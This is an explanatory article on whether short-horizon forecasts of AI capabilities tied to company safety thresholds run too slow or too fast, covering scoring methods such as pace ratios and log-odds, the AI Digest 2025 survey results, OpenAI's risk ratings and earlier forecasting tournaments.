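# Are short-horizon forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities too slow or too fast?

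## What it means for a forecast to be too slow or too fast

Short-horizon AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do up to about two years ahead. Forecasters include AI researchers, users of public prediction websites, staff at organisations that test AI models, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. A forecast is too slow when a capability arrives earlier, or reaches a higher level, than the forecaster predicted, and too fast when it arrives later or reaches a lower level. The scale of measurement and the choice of which forecasts to count can each make forecasts appear to be consistently too slow or too fast when they are not.

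### Dangerous capabilities and their proxies

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could contribute to severe harm. The usual list of these capabilities comes from AI companies' safety policies. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found thresholds in such policies for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps itself running. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) names three categories that the main frontier companies track: hacking, biology and automated AI research.

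The direction of forecasting errors matters because safeguards take time to build. If forecasts are too slow, dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do. If they are too fast, companies and governments pay for precautions they do not yet need, and the people who raised the alarm lose credibility they may want later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. If forecasts err in a known direction, their users can correct for it.

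Hardly anyone forecasts the dangerous capabilities themselves, because few of the thresholds AI companies set for them translate into a question with a checkable answer. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level includes automated operations "against reasonably hardened targets", and reasonable people will disagree about which targets qualify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's "High" level for biology, which requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test that directly. The companies also rely heavily on internal tests, so outsiders often cannot verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

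A forecast needs a resolution, the recorded outcome that decides its score under rules written beforehand. Forecasters therefore use a measurable proxy for the dangerous capability, usually a test score. One proxy for hacking is a practice range where a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best public proxy for autonomous multi-step hacking, but they do not treat success on it as an estimate of how often real crimes would succeed.

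Uplift, another proxy, is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Researchers measure it with a randomised trial, in which people are assigned by chance to work with or without the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organisations apply the word to any gain in human performance, others apply it only to assistance with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another.

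A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures their length by how long a skilled human takes. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the human, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works unattended for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

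Progress on any of these measures may not match progress in what it is meant to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that METR built to measure the automation of AI research. The problems are tidy, with quick feedback and few parallel activities, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how quickly AI will improve on RE-Bench and still expect AI research to be automated sooner than it is.

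### Three forms of forecast

Some forecasts predict what score AI will reach by a given date. For example, a survey that Epoch AI analysed asked people to predict the best result by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a collection of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Such a forecast is too slow if the actual score is higher than predicted.

Other forecasts give a date for a threshold, such as the month when a model will first reach a 24-hour time horizon. These forecasts are too slow if a model reaches the threshold before the predicted date. They are hard to score until a model reaches the threshold, because there is no actual date to compare them with.

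The remaining kind of forecast gives a probability that an event will happen by a deadline. One question in the same survey was how likely OpenAI was to raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. A single forecast like this can hardly be judged too slow or too fast, because events with a 30% chance do happen. An error in either direction shows only over many questions. If a forecaster gives ten events a 30% chance each, about three should occur, and if seven do, the forecasts were probably too slow.

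Asking for dates and asking for probabilities can produce different forecasts, even for the same milestone and the same kind of respondent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined a large survey of AI researchers in which half of the respondents gave dates for set probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for set dates. When asked how many years it would take until machines had a 50% chance of outdoing human workers at every task, the median respondent answered 20. The median respondent who was asked for the probability of this happening within 20 years answered 30%. The researchers' forecasts therefore look faster when they give dates than when they give probabilities. Anyone who compares one group's dates with another group's probabilities may find a difference that comes from the wording of the question.

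### Bias, noise and overconfidence

The signed error for a score is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too slow. For a date, it is the forecast date minus the actual date, so that positive still means too slow. Measures where lower is better, such as perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts text, also use the forecast minus the outcome.

Directional bias means that errors mostly lean one way across many forecasts. With noise, errors can be just as large but are scattered in both directions. Suppose four forecasts of a test score miss by +10, −12, +11 and −9 percentage points, where a plus sign means the actual score was higher than forecast. The average miss is 10.5 points, but the signed errors sum to zero. Four other forecasts miss by +9, +11, +10 and +12. Their average miss is also 10.5 points, but all four were too slow. Readers can't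 tell these cases apart if they are told only that forecasters were "off by ten points".

Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. Their 80% ranges, for example, might contain the outcome only half the time. If the misses fall evenly above and below the ranges, the forecasts have no directional bias. A standard check is to record where each outcome landed within the forecaster's distribution, from 0 (below everything the forecaster thought possible) to 1 (above it all), and plot the results as a histogram. Good forecasts produce a flat histogram. As *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains, bias usually makes the histogram slope towards one side, while ranges that are too narrow pile outcomes up at both ends. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this kind of test to forecasts of AI progress and found no bias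 overall, but only because opposite biases on different kinds of question offset each other. Pooling different kinds of question can therefore hide bias.

A cruder statistic, and often the only one available, is the share of outcomes above the median forecast. A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below, so about half of outcomes should exceed an unbiased forecaster's medians. If an unbiased forecaster made twenty independent forecasts, fifteen or more outcomes would land above the median only about 2% of the time. The statistic ignores the size of the misses, so one extreme result can't distort it much. In surveys, "the median forecast" normally means the middle respondent's answer, which should split outcomes evenly only if respondents gave their own medians rather than, say, their most likely values.

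### Doublings, log-odds and the pace ratio

Raw subtraction works badly for quantities that grow by multiplication. The time horizon is one of these, and people describe its growth by a doubling time, the time in which it doubles. A miss of one hour is enormous when the horizon is 30 minutes and trivial when it is 30 hours. Logarithms put the two on the same footing, because equal ratios become equal distances. The signed error, counted in doublings, is

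log₂(actual ÷ forecast).

The pace ratio is actual progress divided by forecast progress over the same period. Above 1, the forecast was too slow; below 1, too fast. For a doubling quantity,

pace ratio = log₂(actual ÷ start) ÷ log₂(forecast ÷ start).

Suppose a quantity stands at 4 and a forecaster predicts it will reach 16 in a year. It reaches 32. The forecast was for two doublings and three took place, so the forecast was one doubling short and the pace ratio is 3/2. Dividing the actual increase by the predicted increase would instead give 28/12, or about 2.3, and make the same forecast look much worse. The forecast implied a doubling every six months. If growth was steady, the quantity doubled every four months and reached 16 after eight months, four months earlier than predicted.

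Percentage scores need a different treatment because they cannot go above 100. Moving from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of a model's failures. Moving from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them, yet both are gains of nine points. Log-odds reflect the difference. For a score p, written as a fraction,

log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The first gain is about 0.36 on this scale and the second about 2.4. Adamczewski makes the same argument about probabilities, where a small gap near 0 or 100% can represent a far larger disagreement than the same gap near 50%. The pace ratio for scores is the actual change divided by the forecast change, with the start, forecast and outcome all converted to log-odds. If a score starts at 80%, the forecast is 90% and the result is 95%, the ratio is about 1.9, against 1.5 in plain percentage points. Log-odds have no finite value at exactly 0 or 100%, and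 the ratio is unreliable when a test has a practical ceiling below 100%.

The time horizon already uses both scales. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve, which means the log-odds of success change linearly with the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero. The 80% horizon is the length at which they are ln 4, about 1.4, and it is shorter because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

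The pace ratio also has weaknesses. It depends on the starting value, which may be out of date when the forecaster answers. If a score is forecast to rise from 40% to 60% and reaches 70%, the pace ratio is 1.5, measured in percentage points. If the best model had already reached 50% when the forecast was made, the ratio is 2. The ratio can also become very large when the forecast was for almost no change. Finally, the average ratio across a set of forecasts depends on the mix of questions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a similar multiplier to score the group's own scenario of rapid AI progress. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power, so the group preferred to average within categories first, which changed the headline figure.

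### Twenty forecasts, one year

The 2% figure above depends on the forecasts being independent, but AI forecasts made at the same time are far from independent because different tests measure the same few models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, from 55% to 71.7%, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Anyone who failed to foresee o3 was therefore too slow on both tests for the same reason.

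If each pair among twenty errors has a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as uncertain as the average of two independent errors (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). Twenty misses in the same direction could then mostly reflect a single surprise. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for AI systems that make forecasts in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. When one hidden factor such as an election drives many outcomes, a good record may rest on a few lucky guesses. They recommend using several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date. For human forecasts of AI, a handful of questions from each of five years is therefore more informative about a lasting bias than a hundred questions from one year.

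### Counting only what has already happened

Scoring only resolved questions can make accurate forecasts look too slow, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until the deadline passes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred AI milestones a 40% chance of occurring before 2030, and forty will occur. If ten have occurred by the end of 2026, someone who scores only those ten will see that all of them happened and wrongly conclude that the forecaster was far too slow. Questions that ask for a date have the same problem, because early arrivals are recorded first and late ones are still missing.

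Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 random events. At every check before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. The effect also appears in real data. Among 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, only 35 had a deadline after the day Lehmann collected the data, but including them still raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. AI questions are often about open-ended milestones, and a collection with more such questions would show a larger effect.

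The remedy is to drop every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already resolved. Paleka and colleagues recommend nearly the same filter. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters from the start how their probability is spread over time, so that the part covering dates that have passed can be scored without waiting for the rest.

Filtering removes only the error in scoring. Forecasters are also tempted to set their probabilities too high on questions that can resolve early, because a "yes" can earn credit quickly while a "no" has to wait for the deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that this substantially inflated forecasts on Metaculus. Filtering doesn't remove this inflation, because it is in the forecasts themselves. It makes them faster, so it can partly hide a tendency to be too slow.

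## Year-ahead surveys of people who follow AI closely

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, and the AI Futures Project asked people to forecast where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. Everyone forecast the same things for that date, which has now passed, so the results avoid the bias that comes from scoring only forecasts of things that have already happened. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that they promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. After filtering, they had 421 respondents. Every question was optional, and between 317 and 380 people answered each quantitative question.

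According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These were not typical AI researchers, and one would guess beforehand that any bias in their forecasts would be toward being too fast.

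### Five test scores

About half of the survey covered tests related to automating AI research. The pace ratios in the table are calculated from log-odds, except for RE-Bench, where they use plain differences because scores can exceed 1. Figures in brackets use the o3 model's reported score as the starting point, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open.

| Test | What it measures | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
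|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems (0 is the starting code, 1 an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 repairs to real Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 (0.5) |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
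| FrontierMath | Several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 (1.0) |

Four of the five outcomes lie above the median forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that each forecast is the median of the respondents' own medians. So if the group were unbiased and its errors independent, at least four of the five outcomes would land above the forecast about 19% of the time (6 of the 32 possible patterns). Errors on tests of the same few models are not independent, which makes a lopsided result even more likely.

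Two of the four margins are also tiny. The RE-Bench result exceeded the forecast by 0.03 and the FrontierMath result by 0.7 percentage points. Either margin could have been larger with different testing. The RE-Bench result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better had they been tested. On FrontierMath, the 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own testing and the final result from Epoch AI's, which often gives somewhat lower scores (its best figure for o3 was 18.7%). The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, but people who answered before the o3 announcement were about 30 points too low and those who answered after it were about 10 points too high.

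OSWorld looks like a stronger case of a forecast that was too slow. Computer science students complete 72.4% of its tasks. Respondents expected AI to close most of the gap to that score in a year, and AI closed all of it. But OSWorld's maintainers keep changing it, and a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks, so the starting score and the outcome come from somewhat different tests. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, which would give a pace ratio of 1.2.

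That leaves SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, where the misses are clear and go in opposite directions.

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was too fast from each of three starting scores, but the size of the error depends on which is used. Respondents forecast 88% (1.99 in log-odds), and the outcome was 80.9% (1.44). From a starting score of 55% (0.20), they forecast a gain of 1.79 in log-odds and the actual gain was 1.24, or 0.7 times the forecast. From o3's 71.7% (0.93), the forecast gain was 1.06 and the actual gain was 0.51, or 0.5 times the forecast. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept o3's score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and their rules allowed only one. The best score they accepted from December 2024 was 62%, and from there the actual gain was 0.6 times the forecast.

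Respondents had sensible reasons for forecasting a high score. They argued that software repair suits models trained to reason step by step, that companies work hard to raise this score, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Many forecast close to 90%, roughly where they expected scores to level off. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling and advised forecasters not to draw strong conclusions from it. The many models Epoch AI had run itself had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median respondent expected one model to do about as well as all of them combined.

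Part of the error on Cybench came from the survey itself. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%. If respondents had known this and had forecast the same gain in log-odds from the higher start, their median would have been about 71% instead of 62%, and the pace ratio about 1.5 instead of 1.9. The out-of-date starting score accounts for nearly half of the 20-point miss, and the rest is still larger than the miss on SWE-bench Verified.

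Epoch AI looked for the other causes in the few dozen written explanations that respondents left. Many stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate the existing trend, while others expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores. The tasks were indeed hard, and the fastest professional team had needed almost 25 hours for the hardest one, but their difficulty was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had managed to set up, or 82%, and would still have scored 80% if the missing task were counted as a failure.

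A best score also depends on how much effort goes into getting it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a statistical forecast for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, separates low from high "elicitation", meaning the gains from tuning a model's prompts, tools and supporting software. AI Digest's respondents had to give one number that accounted for both elicitation and their guess about whether anyone would run the test and publish the result.

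Cybench is the only one of the five tests that measures hacking directly, and respondents underestimated progress on it the most. On RE-Bench, the test closest to AI research, the median forecast was almost exactly right. This may be partly luck, since some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score possible according to the information in the survey.

### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

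The most direct questions about dangerous capabilities concerned OpenAI's risk ratings. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, before accounting for safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level by the end of 2025.

| Area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
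| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |

All three ratings that could rise did, while the forecasts implied about one and a half rises on average. If the three events were independent, the probability of all three was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or about 12%. They probably weren't independent, because one strong model can raise several ratings at once. With the strongest possible link between them, the probability would be 30%, the same as for the least likely of the three. Even unbiased forecasters would therefore see this result about 12% to 30% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too slow.

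Nearly all of the hint comes from biology. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26. This score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On cybersecurity and autonomy alone, the medians score a respectable 0.14.

The biology question also has the most debatable resolution. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework with one that tracks biological and chemical capability differently, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous. The final results list it as a "yes". Epoch AI justifies this by applying the old definition of "high" and judging that GPT-5.2 seems to have met it. That may well be right, but Epoch AI made the judgement after the fact. If the question is excluded, two events with forecast probabilities of 60% and 65% both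 happened, which would be unremarkable.

The old definition of "high" also helps to explain why respondents put the chance so low. A model could meet it either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat, even a known one. Many respondents focused on the first route, which was harder, and argued that models would struggle to come up with novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were correct about that, but the second route was enough on its own, and they did not expect models to give non-experts that much help. Better evidence appeared shortly after the survey closed, when OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that gathers and analyses information online, and reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

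OpenAI also rates its own models. It runs many of the tests, interprets the results, and can rewrite the categories, as it did in April. A "yes" therefore records a decision by the company, and respondents had to forecast its behaviour as well as the capability. Some thought OpenAI would be slow to admit to a higher risk. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (2025), a forum post that called for more respondents, considered it plausible that AI would max out the hacking test before OpenAI's board agreed to raise the cybersecurity rating. The rating went up first, when Deep Research reached "medium" for cybersecurity. The o3-mini model also reached "medium" for autonomy, and both ratings came before the April change. A company that is unsure may also choose the higher rating as a precaution, in which case the rise is weaker evidence of what its models can do.

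### Revenue and public concern

The last two questions were about AI's effects on the wider world. They don't measure dangerous capabilities, but the answers show how far off the same respondents could be in either direction.

Their revenue forecast was much too slow. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Counted in doublings from the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion, the pace ratio is 1.5. That starting figure was also out of date, because its OpenAI component dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the combined figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. If respondents had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to this number, they would have forecast about $22 billion, still well below the outcome. Some may have confused annualised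 revenue with the total for the year, although only two of the 33 who explained their reasoning clearly had the yearly total in mind.

Respondents expected public concern to grow much faster than it did. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.45% had been naming computers or advancing technology. Respondents forecast that this share would reach 2% by the end of 2025, a little over two doublings, but it reached 0.625%, about half of one doubling. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to capture public attention.

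### The forecasters who leaned the other way

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specialises in forecasting AI, came third in the survey. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about progress on almost every test. The main exception was FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before o3 was announced. She did reasonably well on OpenAI's ratings and somewhat overestimated public concern. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, hardly more than the median respondent. As she noted, her results were the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

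Other forecasters had results similar to Cotra's. Three AI Futures Project staff who forecast under their own names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The AI Futures Project reports that they did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. They did worst relative to other respondents where they expected too much progress, which was on SWE-bench Verified for Jonas Vollmer and on RE-Bench for Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo. So some of the highest-ranked forecasters were too fast on tests of coding and AI research, while the median forecast was slightly too slow on most tests. If the respondents had been more like Cotra, the same five outcomes could have suggested that forecasts were too fast.

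Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher forecasts for the tests, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the survey's scoring scale, where higher was better and totals ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 on the five tests and the second 0.059. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

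The group was about right on test scores, but this doesn't show that its median forecast of human-level AI in 2030 is also right. The AI Futures Project calls that inference naive, and respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the scores just as well as the others. Someone who doubts that the tests measure what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still have long timelines.

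### Were the ranges too narrow?

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers to record their forecasts with overconfidence in mind. Many people he spoke to had very confident opinions about AI's future, and he thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier. He also argued that people forget what they considered impossible only a few years ago.

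AI Digest's respondents could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, which allows a check on this kind of overconfidence. Epoch AI counted how many of the ranges contained the outcome:

| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 87% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 77% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73% |
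| Cybench | 130 | 70% |
| Revenue | 111 | 58% |

The ranges for the five tests contained the outcome 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should. Including revenue and public concern lowers the share to 77%, so the respondents as a group were only slightly overconfident. Their ranges were too narrow on some questions, most of all revenue, where more than two in five missed the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, but the ranges were wide enough to allow for the error.

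The result probably overstates how well forecasters do in general. Fewer than two in five of the people who answered a question also gave a valid range for it, and those who did probably thought harder about their uncertainty. The result also rests on only seven outcomes, and a single surprise can fall outside many people's ranges at once, as the one on revenue did for 47 of the 111.

### The 2026 edition

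AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover test scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The deadline is the end of December 2026, and until then early signs will tend to make forecasters look too slow, as they do on any unresolved question.

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, copied several of the survey's questions. Its prices reflect what its traders expected, which may differ from what the survey's respondents said. One question was about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into a single score. The best model scored 154 in January, and the index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, which would bring it to roughly 170 by the end of the year. Early in 2026, prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied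 a median of about 172, so traders expected progress only slightly faster than the trend.

They expected faster growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete. In March the median on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was just under four months. The survey's own organisers had expected slower growth, but in April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Eli Lifland), partly because new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her own time-horizon forecast for the year seemed clearly too conservative.

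Revenue again seems to be growing very quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, more than three times what they and xAI together had at the end of 2025. Respondents to the first survey had been almost exactly right about the FrontierMath score, at 40%, and by September it had risen to 94%.

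## Forecasting tournaments and public platforms

AI Digest's survey tested one group of forecasters over one year. Tournaments and public forecasting websites have resolved AI forecasts from several other years, starting with Metaculus questions from 2019. Their participants mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, often by more than AI Digest's respondents did. But they overestimated some other things, such as the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers.

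### Contests on test scores, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June 2022. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, reappeared in later tournaments. MATH consists of problems from American contests for the best high-school mathematicians, and Planned Obsolescence estimates that most college-educated adults would solve well under half of them.

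| Test | What it measures | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too slow |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |

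In log-odds, the pace ratio was 3.9 on MATH (starting score 6.9%) and 1.8 on MMLU (starting score 44%). The highest ratio for any test in AI Digest's survey was 1.9, on Cybench.

The MATH result depended heavily on timing. The best score was about 7% until the day the forecasts resolved, when Google announced its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too fast. But the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20%.

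AI researchers probably did no better. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than Hypermind's forecasters did. Alexander Wei, then his doctoral student, predicted a score of 30% by July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a statement in which Wei recalled thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

The next year's forecasts were much better. In July 2022, just after the surprise, Steinhardt published forecasts for 30 June 2023. The best MATH score on that date was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, slightly above it. Metaculus users did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far above the range they thought likely. So only some forecasters corrected their bias within a year of a bad miss.

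### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in these subjects, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

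Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to them:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
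| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three tests, these figures are presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions. The experts' forecasts were too slow on all three tests, but no result would have surprised them much, and their QuALITY forecast was nearly right. The superforecasters did worse. The MATH and MMLU scores would both have fallen above their 80% range, which typically leaves out the top and bottom 10%.

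The Olympiad figures need more caution. Participants forecast the year in which AI would first win gold, and the question resolved in 2025 only because AI won. Otherwise it would still be open and would not be among the 38. Scoring only what has already happened creates a selection effect that makes forecasters look too slow. Without the Olympiad, the averages rise to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, but both groups were still clearly too slow.

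The three tests also shouldn't be counted as three separate surprises, because all of them measure language models and the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament is only partly informative about forecasts less than two years ahead, since the test questions asked about scores in 2024, roughly two years away, and the Olympiad result came almost three years after the forecasts.

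The participants also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The median superforecaster expected $35 million and the median expert $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million, so the superforecasters were too slow here as well.

Both groups forecast much faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.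 Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from optimism about technology in general, or about their own fields.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

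The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on long-run risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The superforecasters' errors on MATH and MMLU are therefore little help in judging whether they also underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this century.

### Would simple extrapolation have done better?

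The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual participants beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

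These comparisons cover all 38 questions, and the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. AI test scores can change much faster. A forecast of no change would have been too low by 43 percentage points on the 2022 MATH score and by about 24 on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters were also too low, by 38 points on MATH and about 10 on MMLU, but they still did better than a forecast of no change.

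Extrapolation works only if the forecaster chooses the right trend. When MATH's creators published the test in January 2021, they found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Planned Obsolescence quotes this as a sign of how hard the test seemed at the time. Anyone who extended that trend would have forecast a low score for 2022, as Hypermind's forecasters did. The tournament's result is therefore a poor argument for replacing human forecasts of AI with simple trend lines, even though trend lines did well on its questions overall.

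### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high-school students with six problems, together worth 42 points. In July 2025, AI models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, the minimum for gold. OpenAI's was an experimental model it had not released. Google had scored 28 the year before.

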